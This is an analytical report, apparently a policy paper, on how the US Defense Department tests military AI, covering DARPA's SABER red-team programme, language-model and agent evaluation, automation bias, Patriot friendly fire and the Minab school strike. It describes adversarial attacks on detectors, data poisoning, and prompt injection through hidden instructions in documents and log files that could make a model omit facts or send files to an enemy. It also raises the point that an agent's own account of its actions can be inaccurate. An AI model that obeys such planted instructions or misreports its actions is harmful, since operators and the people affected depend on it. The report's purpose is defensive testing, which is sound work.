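The test includes a plain board because a cautious vehicle may slow down for anything unusual. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the driving software from RACER, DARPA's off-road programme, slows down for an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones. (RACER may supply SABER's ground vehicle. A prospective bidder assumed so in a question, and DARPA did not correct the assumption.) In the example, the pattern accounts for only 2 of the 5 km/h lost. The plain board would account for the other 3, and an army would want to know about that effect too.

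Average speed is easy to measure but incomplete. A vehicle that stops safely when it can't interpret its surroundings can have a lower average speed than one that keeps driving towards a ditch. Testers should also record damage, wrong turns and each time the supervisor takes over. DARPA plans to consider how attacks affect the supervisor's decisions.

Some attacks may not fit the exercise schedule. Tampering with training data works only if the blue team later trains on those data, and DARPA would not guarantee bidders that the team would do so. But the exercises include a working system for retraining models, so the red team can at least test whether bad data get through.

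### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, *R*, with a formula:

*R* = 1 / (*θP* × *P* + *θT* × *T* + *θC* × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower *P* means a more damaging attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The three weights add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises. The red team should raise *R* above its baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

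In the example, the patterned board cut the vehicle's speed from 20 to 15 km/h, so *P* is 0.75. Suppose *T* is 0.6, *C* is 0.4, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. *R* is then 1 / 0.625, or 1.6. If the team makes the same board more quickly and cheaply, so that *T* falls to 0.15 and *C* to 0.1, *R* rises to about 2.3. This increase meets the 40% target, though the board slows the vehicle no more than before. DARPA has good reason to reward this, because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack many times.

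But an attack that does nothing can also score well under the formula. With *P* at 1 and both *T* and *C* at 0.1, *R* is 1.8, about 14% above the baseline and enough to pass the second experiment. Giving performance more weight would make this less likely, and publishing *P*, *T* and *C* separately would make it obvious. Bastian's slides, read literally, define *P* for the drone as its failure rate under attack divided by its normal success rate, so a stronger attack would score worse. The definition in the call for bids does not have this problem.

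Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the latest tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. SABER tests this by comparing the red team with its own first attempt. After nine months, however, the team will also know the vehicle much better, so a rising score would not prove that the new tools caused the improvement. DARPA could separate the effect of the tools from that of experience by having a second team, equally experienced with the vehicle, attack it using only the old tools.

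### Contracts and progress

DARPA expected to start SABER in November 2025 but awarded the first known contracts in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists Lockheed Martin's contract at up to $4.7 million and estimates that it funds about 11 full-time staff. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) put BAE Systems' contract at $3.9 million and noted that others might follow. In May, Kitware (2026), the developer of NRTK, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

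These three contracts come to about $12.6 million. DARPA has not given a total for the programme and told bidders only that the budget was "limited".

Counted from February 2026, the 24-month schedule puts the ground-vehicle exercise between June 2026 and February 2027 and the drone exercise between March and November 2027. If DARPA has kept to that schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments had taken place by the end of November 2026. No results appear to be public, including the baseline, so SABER provides no public evidence so far on whether attacks on AI work in the field.

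### How far the findings will reach

Bastian argued that the red team's methods should carry over to other systems because the vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. Two machines are a small sample of military AI, but a method that works on both would support that argument. If a method works on the vehicle but fails on the drone, the team will not know which of the five differences was responsible and will need further trials that change one at a time.

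Much of what the red team learns will probably stay secret. Participants in the field experiments need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA has good reason for this, since a detailed report of a successful attack could help an enemy. But secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check the results, and an office buying a different vehicle with the same camera may never hear that the camera is vulnerable. DARPA could reduce the second problem by telling other programme offices which part is affected and what kind of weakness it has, while restricting the instructions for exploiting it.

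The red team has some advantages over an enemy, such as information about the vehicle and repeated access to it, but an enemy has more time, more people and no rules about which components to attack. Specialists who arrive with printers and attack programs may also overlook the cardboard box, which would score well under DARPA's formula because it costs almost nothing. Adding a few ordinary soldiers to the red team would be an inexpensive way to find such ideas.

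DARPA put defence outside SABER's scope. The red team will share the weaknesses it finds, but the blue team has to repair them as part of its other work. The blue team may also change the model for unrelated reasons. RACER's software can adapt a model to new terrain in about a day, while SABER's experiments are two or three months apart. By the time a report arrives, the vehicle may be running a model that no longer has the weakness or has a different one.

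Developers could keep up better by saving the sensor recordings from each successful attack and running every new model on them before installing it. This would take hours instead of months. They would still need to repeat some runs with the vehicle on the range, because a recording cannot show where the new model would have driven.

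## Testing language models and AI agents

DARPA left generative AI, which produces text or images, out of SABER, and DoD's manual for operational testing does not cover it either. But more than half of DoD's personnel have used a language model at work, and DoD is bringing such models into planning and targeting. Testers can reuse some of their methods for vehicle detectors, such as keeping test data secret, but they lack the declared use and correct label that those methods depend on.

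### What changes with a general model

A language model is harder to test than a vehicle detector, which has one task and a right answer for every test image. An officer might use the same language model in one morning to summarise an intelligence report, check a supply table and draft an order. Good summaries of the report could be worded very differently, and a fluent summary could omit the most important point. Experts would disagree on some questions, such as where to send a reserve brigade.

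The supplier also keeps control of the model. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of purchases at DoD and three civilian agencies, found that companies sometimes introduced AI where an agency had stated no specific requirement for it. Agencies also bought AI as a continuing service. A supplier can then replace the model without changing the interface, and earlier test results may no longer apply. DoD's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from these purchases, including which contract terms on testing had worked, but DoD agreed to change this.

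The "reliable" principle assumes "explicit, well-defined uses", but "office work" is too broad to be one. DoD could treat each use as a separate system, for example "summarising English maintenance reports of up to 20 pages for a mechanic who has the originals". Testers could work with a definition that specific, but users invent new uses faster than anyone can define them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical specialists working beside US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps during the war with Iran. This is a sensible way to find out what people need, but it leaves no fixed list of uses to test in advance.

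CDAO's *Responsible AI* pledges that DoD will not develop or deploy AI unless it aligns with the ethical principles. Nobody can check whether a general chatbot meets the "reliable" principle until someone has declared what the chatbot is for.

### GenAI.mil and the Agent Network

In December 2025 DoD opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. An official told a conference that by September 2026, 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million personnel had used the site, about 500,000 of them almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Staff had also built 100,000 agents with it. DoD plans to put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

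*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure a day later. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total number of people who have ever used the site, so the officials must have counted differently or one of them had old numbers. Rare errors matter even at the lower figure. If 500,000 people each make ten requests a day and one answer in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, the site produces 5,000 such mistakes a day.

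The Agent Network is closer to combat. DoD unveiled it on 25 June 2026 as a project for AI agents that help with operational planning, predictive targeting and decisions under human supervision, according to the news site MeriTalk. CDAO leads it with the military commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The agents are meant to handle work from campaign planning to the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Testing how well the agents plan would provide little evidence of how well they perform in targeting.

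### Benchmarks built from military work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. To build one for report summaries, testers could collect 300 real reports and have experienced analysts list the facts that each summary must contain. Graders then count omitted and invented facts separately, because they are different faults and a summary can have both. Some tasks should require information that is missing from the report, so that testers can check whether the model's output states that it is missing. Two people should grade a sample independently, because the scores are unreliable if graders disagree. If a second language model's grades match theirs on that sample, it can grade the rest.

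Officials have mostly offered anecdotes instead. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that one official said AI cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, and another said his staff called an AI-generated report their best in five years. DoD could test such claims by asking readers to grade reports without knowing which ones a model drafted, and by checking every figure in the reports.

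A result from October 2026 compared planning teams using agents from Thunderforge, a DoD planning project, with control groups. The teams with agents finished their mission analysis 36% faster, with work of equal or better quality, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. It credits the result to an unnamed defence research organisation and also promotes an eBook by Scale AI, which sells such software. Without the number of teams or the method of judging quality, a buyer cannot tell how far to trust the 36%.

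### The pilot in military medicine

CDAO has also asked large groups of users to look for failures. In a pilot that ended in late 2024, more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested language models for military medicine and found over 800 vulnerabilities (CDO Magazine, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, 2025). They compared how well three models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions (DistilINFO, *Essential DoD GenAI Testing Breakthrough Revealed*). CDAO announced the results in January 2025.

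It is useful to involve clinicians because they can spot a dangerous omission that a programmer would miss. But 800 problems found in a deliberate search are not a failure rate. They would amount to one problem in ten conversations if the participants held 8,000 conversations, and one in a hundred if they held 80,000.

The test data may be the more useful product. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that CDAO and Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the pilot, planned to turn the findings into repeatable datasets for evaluating later models. Testers could then take a prompt that exposed a failure in 2024 and run it on every new model within minutes, but they would still need people to find new failures.

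### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely word. Rewording a question can also change the answer, and DARPA warns that there is no reason to expect the same answer even when the rewording is simple.

Testers can measure this by collecting *n* answers and comparing every pair. If *B* is the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1, the inconsistency score is

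*I* = average of [1 − *B*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)] over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs

Suppose a model gives three answers about a damaged destroyer: "withdraw the ship and propose talks", "pull the vessel back and offer negotiations", and "keep the ship there and send two more". If the similarities between pairs of answers are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the differences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is their average, 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.47.

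In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) applied this score to a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They asked five models to advise the president and collected 20 answers in each of 20 runs per model. The BERTScore software measured similarity by matching words according to their meaning in context.

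To interpret the scores, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping similar wording gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models' answers differed by at least this much in the crisis, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible responses to give.

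With the temperature set to zero, four of the models still gave different answers to 20 versions of the prompt that meant the same thing, though the answers varied much less than at the normal temperature. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country making the decision produced more variation, but different advice may be appropriate in a different crisis.

The score measures differences between texts, which are not always differences between decisions. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 although both proposed going to the United Nations and opening direct talks. They differed on practical steps: one proposed withdrawing the destroyer, and the other proposed authorising flares and sound cannons. The study also had no human advisers for comparison. Its models date from 2023 and 2024, so its results do not describe current models, although the method works on any model.

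An average can also hide a rare and dangerous answer. If 19 of 20 answers recommend talks and one recommends an attack, only 19 of the 190 pairs of answers disagree. If those pairs score 0.7 and the others score 0.08, the average is 0.14, well below the threshold. Testers should therefore read the outliers as well as calculate the score. They should also test the quality of the advice separately, because a model that gives the same bad advice every time scores zero.

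### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it does not reliably separate the user's instructions from the documents' text. An opponent can exploit this by planting an instruction in a document that the other side is likely to collect, perhaps in white letters on a white page. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against such instructions by adapting their attacks.

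To test for this, a team could take 200 reports that mention a bridge and add a hidden instruction to leave the bridge out of any summary. Suppose the model omits the bridge from 34 summaries of the altered reports and from 4 summaries of the originals. The instruction then raises the omission rate by about 15 percentage points. The team should vary the wording, language and position of the instruction, and let a red team revise it each time it fails. The test should also include genuine intercepted orders, which the model must report without obeying, because a filter that deletes every command would make the model useless for intelligence work.

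An attack that rarely works can still be a serious risk if an opponent can repeat it. If a planted instruction works in one of every 100 documents on average, and the attempts are independent, an opponent who plants 500 has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot might produce a misleading summary, while an agent with access to e-mail might send files to the enemy.

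### Agents in simulated networks

The Army wants agents that can defend its computer networks. Its Project Griffin is meant to read data from network sensors and act against intruders automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). An Army official worried about having "a bunch of agents roaming around" that an enemy could attack. Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

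Testers can try such agents on a copy of a network, with simulated users and a red team. They give the agent the same permissions it would have in service, start an attack and record every action. Then they restore the network and repeat the run. They need the full record because an agent that stops 92 of 100 attacks may also have disconnected a working supply server in ten of the runs. Some attacks should target the agent itself, for example through instructions planted in the log files it reads. Testers should check what happened on the network instead of relying on the agent's own account.

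The longer a task is, the more reliable each step must be. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake in about 67% of runs, if mistakes are independent. It may do better if it notices and corrects its errors, or worse if an early error causes mistakes in every later step. Adding agents that check one another helps less if they all use the same model, because they may miss the same errors.

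### The generative AI toolkit and MAGNET

CDAO presents its generative AI toolkit and its general Responsible AI Toolkit as resources for managing risk throughout a product's life. A team could use the general toolkit's Statements of Concern for a language model. One statement might be "The model will obey instructions in captured documents". The team could limit the agent's permissions as the remedy and use the bridge test as the measure, though someone would still have to choose the pass mark, as with the vehicle detector.

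MAGNET (Mathematical Assurance of Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit) tests predictions about models. Kitware is developing it under a $3.7 million contract from DARPA's AI Quantified programme, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). MAGNET records each claim by the programme's theorists, along with its assumptions, on an "evaluation card", then runs experiments to test it.

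A theory might predict, for instance, that a model with 95% accuracy at both reading map coordinates and calculating distances will solve at least 90% of problems that combine the two. If the model solves only 84% of 1,000 such problems, the prediction has failed. A successful theory would let DoD testers learn something about uses they had not tried. MAGNET was a prototype in 2025. In August 2026, Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) still described the success and failure of leading models as difficult to predict.

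### What fits into 30 days

DoD's January 2026 strategy memo requires the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. Computers can do much of the testing in that time. Running 2,000 benchmark tasks 20 times each produces 40,000 answers, which takes a little over two hours at ten seconds per answer with 50 requests running at once. An expert who spends five minutes grading each answer would need more than 3,300 hours to grade them all, but two experts could each grade the same sample of 600 in 50 hours.

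| Test | Can software run it? | Does it fit in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with checkable answers | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated and reworded questions | Yes, but people should read the outliers | Yes |
| Known hidden instructions | Yes | Yes |
| New hidden instructions | Partly; a red team has to adapt them | A short trial does |
| Agents in a simulated network | Mostly | Yes, if the simulation already exists |
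| Expert grading of open-ended answers | Partly | A sample does |
| Missions with real staff and equipment | No | Rarely |

This schedule works only if testers have built the tasks, simulations and grading rules before the model arrives. CDAO argued in its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, that test tools must fit into the process developers use to build and update models. The supplier controls that process for a commercial model, so DoD needs its own tests ready to run on delivery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a shared repository of benchmarks, which would save each office from building its own.

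An automated comparison of an old and a new model should report the new model's new mistakes as well as the average scores. If the old model completes 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly and the new one completes 920, the new model may have corrected 60 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. Users who had learned where the old model fails would not expect those 40.

Adding a new supplier has taken longer than 30 days. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) described as months of security testing. Updates from suppliers DoD has already approved could move faster, since much of the work on accounts and data protection would carry over.

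Field trials are the hardest tests to fit between model releases, because staff need time to learn a tool and exercises are scheduled separately. If a supplier releases a model every 60 days and DoD fields each one 30 days later, a 90-day trial that begins on the day a model is released will end on the day DoD replaces that model with the next one.

DoD could avoid this by releasing models in stages. A new model could take over low-risk office work after the automated tests. Planning and targeting tools would keep an older version until staff had tried the new one in an exercise, and the contract would have to stop the supplier from changing or withdrawing the older version in the meantime. Smaller, specialised models would also help, because a model with one purpose is easier to test. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, wants models that are "fit for purpose" in order to save computing power.

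## Testing operators and monitoring systems in service

A model that does well on every benchmark can still do harm if its users accept its mistakes. Under DoD's AI principles, people should exercise judgment ("responsible") and understand the system ("traceable"), and there must be a way to stop it ("governable"). Testers therefore have to test operators as well as software, and keep checking after a system enters service, because the crews, the enemy and the surroundings may change.

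### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A person may act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or overlook something because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

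Testers can measure automation bias by planting known errors and counting how many users catch. Suppose they make the Army's vehicle detector miss 100 vehicles in a set of videos. Analysts working with the detector find 60 of those vehicles, while a similar group working without it finds 85, so using the detector made the first group miss 25 more. Without the second group, testers could not tell whether analysts had relied too much on the software or the vehicles were just hard to see.

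The planted errors also need to be rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst will stay alert if wrong results appear every few minutes, but may not if they appear once a week. If testers plant one error in every 500 results, they need 25,000 results to observe 50 errors. Units could spread such a test over months of routine training.

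### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing.

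Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

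These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI and not only automation bias. The drop to 16% is also based on only 25 participants, who answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, but they still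 followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests that trained users will take test results into account if someone tells them what they are.

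The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials used for this figure matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment did not measure errors of omission, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce a long watch. After crews of Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, had shot down two friendly aircraft, an Army general asked how to keep the crews alert. He described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

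### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the friendly-fire incidents, gives the fullest public account. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that in the first friendly-fire incident, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

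*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the off switch that commanders improvised in response. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the target with its own sensor and found a US Navy F-18.

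Patriot used logic programmed by engineers rather than machine learning, but its crews had a similar job to people who supervise AI today. The software, their training and the Army's doctrine all failed them. Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct this, and training did not cover it. Crews practised routines in a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question". The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption.

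The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot faced only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties. To show beforehand that the error rate was lower than that, testers would have needed about 60,000 sorties without a mistake. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

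The Army later tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct many of these faults. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, and that the crews' training was again inadequate. These results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said the strike killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article summarising Bloomberg's reporting, gives a lower count of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

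The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2026 the school had its own website.

Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that US Central Command used coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Accounts differ on why nobody corrected the data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the military's computer systems were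 not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three people told CNN that the software for preparing targets had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". Both accounts may be true, since a planner could miss the note and also dismiss a general warning.

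AI's role is disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials acknowledged that the Maven Smart System helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blamed people. Semafor adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and the base was neither.

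DoD's unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report. The newsletter's headline, that DoD "blames AI", therefore overstates AI's role. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that it was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how, by November, the company was presenting civilian protection as a selling point. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

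No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed an entry already in a database. In the second case, the software may have worked as designed and still contributed if planners assumed that a target on the screen had passed a recent check.

DoD opened an independent investigation of the Iran school strike in March, and Central Command received its findings in April. An official told reporters that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures that went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July. DoD had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

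### What testing could have caught

Testing Maven's image recognition would probably not have prevented the strike. A model that finds a building in a satellite image has worked correctly, even if a database wrongly lists the building as part of a naval base.

A test of the whole targeting process would have had a better chance of exposing the fault that the Los Angeles Times described. Testers could take 100 real target records, change 20 so that a clinic or school now occupies the site, and place the evidence where analysts would normally find it. They would then count how many of the 20 the staff approved. To check the connections between systems, they could enter a note in one database and see whether it reached the people planning the strike.

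The exercise would have to run at wartime speed. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Ten teams splitting those targets and working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. Staff who catch 19 of the 20 changed records with an hour for each target might catch far fewer in 14 minutes.

Testing cannot stop a commander from ignoring a warning. Engineers can make the software block approval of a target until someone has checked recent images, and testers can confirm that the block works, but senior officials could still order its removal. A test also shows only how the staff performed at the time, so its results no longer apply if DoD later cuts the office that checks for civilians.

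### Monitoring after fielding

Testers need logs to keep test results current. For each alert, a useful log records the image, the sensor's settings, the place and time, the model's version and confidence, what the operator decided, and how long the decision took. If operators accept 99.9% of alerts within two seconds, the model may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking. Testers can distinguish the two by planting a few errors and seeing whether operators catch them.

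Engineers can also look for drift in the model's inputs, often before anyone knows whether its answers were right. DataEval, the JATIC tool for examining images, includes a shift tool that looks for statistical differences between operational and training data, according to OpenTeams. One standard measure of such a difference is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

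*F*(*x*) is the share of training values that are no higher than *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the same share for the new data. *D* is 0 if the two samples have the same distribution and 1 if every value in one sample is lower than every value in the other.

Suppose five training images have average brightness values of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a snowfall, five new images have values of 75, 80, 85, 95 and 100.

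| Brightness *x* | Training images at or below *x* | New images at or below *x* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The largest gap is 0.8, so *D* is 0.8. With five images in each sample, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. With 100 in each, chance would produce a gap above roughly 0.19 only 5% of the time, so 0.8 would be overwhelming evidence of a change. With 100,000 in each, the same threshold falls to about 0.006, and the alarm would go off for differences too small to matter. Engineers therefore also need to decide how large a shift must be before they act on it. They should count a long video of one road as a single observation or close to it, for the same reason that testers do.

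A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but the model may still perform well, as a detector might in snow. Concept drift is more dangerous because the right answer changes while the images may stay the same. The building in Minab could have looked much the same from above after it stopped being part of the base, in which case a drift test on images would have found nothing.

### Who decides what to do

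In his 2022 briefing, Elliott asked which interventions suit which circumstances once a system is in service, and left the question open. In one workable arrangement, the unit's commander could restrict a system immediately, for example by banning its use over snow, while the programme office retrains and retests the model. Someone outside the programme would then decide whether the system returns to full use, because the office that bought it has a reason to keep it running. The plan should set in advance a trigger such as recall below 85% on a checked sample.

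In 2003, after the F-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, stepped in and barred the units from firing without its specific permission. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that it also made Patriot largely unusable, because permission would often have come too late to stop a missile. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles.

DoD has no comparable rule for AI targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, objects that nothing requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. In March 2026, the month after the Minab strike, DoD made Maven a formal long-term programme.

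### When nobody learns the truth

All these decisions would be easier if armed forces knew how often a system was right. Test images are labelled with the correct answer, but in war the force may never learn whether the system identified a target correctly. The strike may destroy the evidence, the enemy may control the area, or a vehicle that the detector missed may drive away unnoticed.

Suppose a unit attacks 1,000 targets that an AI system identified, and later finds out whether the system was right about 200 of them. If it was right about 190, the unit might report that the system was 95% accurate. But the true figure would be 19% if the other 800 were all wrong, and 99% if they were all right. The 200 are unlikely to be typical, since they are probably in places that troops reached or drones could easily film. The unit would learn more by choosing 100 strikes at random and making a serious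 effort to investigate each one.

Even well-instrumented systems leave doubt about what happened. The Defense Science Board could confirm only eight of Patriot's nine missile interceptions and judged the ninth a probable success. It also found too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

Outside groups can sometimes check the results. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm had increased. This does not prove Maven caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes can change at the same time as the software. DoD could help settle such questions by recording which strikes relied on AI.

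### Testing the off switch

Air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control" long before DoD adopted the "governable" principle. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined this requirement, and in his experience officials often considered "a warm body at the system's control station" enough to meet it.

A deactivation test should measure whether the operator can stop the system in time. Testers introduce a fault when the operator does not expect it, then time how long the operator takes to notice it and press the switch, and how long the machine takes to stop. Suppose a drone would fire eight seconds after choosing a wrong target. Over 40 runs, operators stop it in six seconds on average, but in six runs they take more than eight. The drone would therefore fire on the wrong target in 15% of runs, even though the average stopping time is within the limit.

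Testers must also check what turning a system off does and what happens when someone turns it on again. Patriot's standby setting stopped the launchers but left the automatic firing mode active, and the officer who restored the launchers either did not know this or forgot. A test in which crews repeatedly switched between standby and ready, with a false missile on the screen, could have revealed the danger. When planning software such as Maven is turned off, staff have to work without it, so an exercise should include a day without the software.

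A remote off switch is useless once jamming cuts a drone's radio link. The drone then has to stop by itself, at the limits of time and area it is expected to respect under Directive 3000.09. Testers can block the link, send a stop command, and confirm that the drone still ends its attack on time. They should repeat the run with a false satellite navigation signal, which may lead the drone out of its permitted area.

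Strict limits make such drones less useful militarily, since an enemy could defend itself by jamming them until their time runs out. Commanders will be tempted to allow more time or remove the limit. If they remove it, nobody can stop a drone that has lost its link, and the only protection against a wrong attack is how well the drone did in tests before launch.

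## Whether the rules bind

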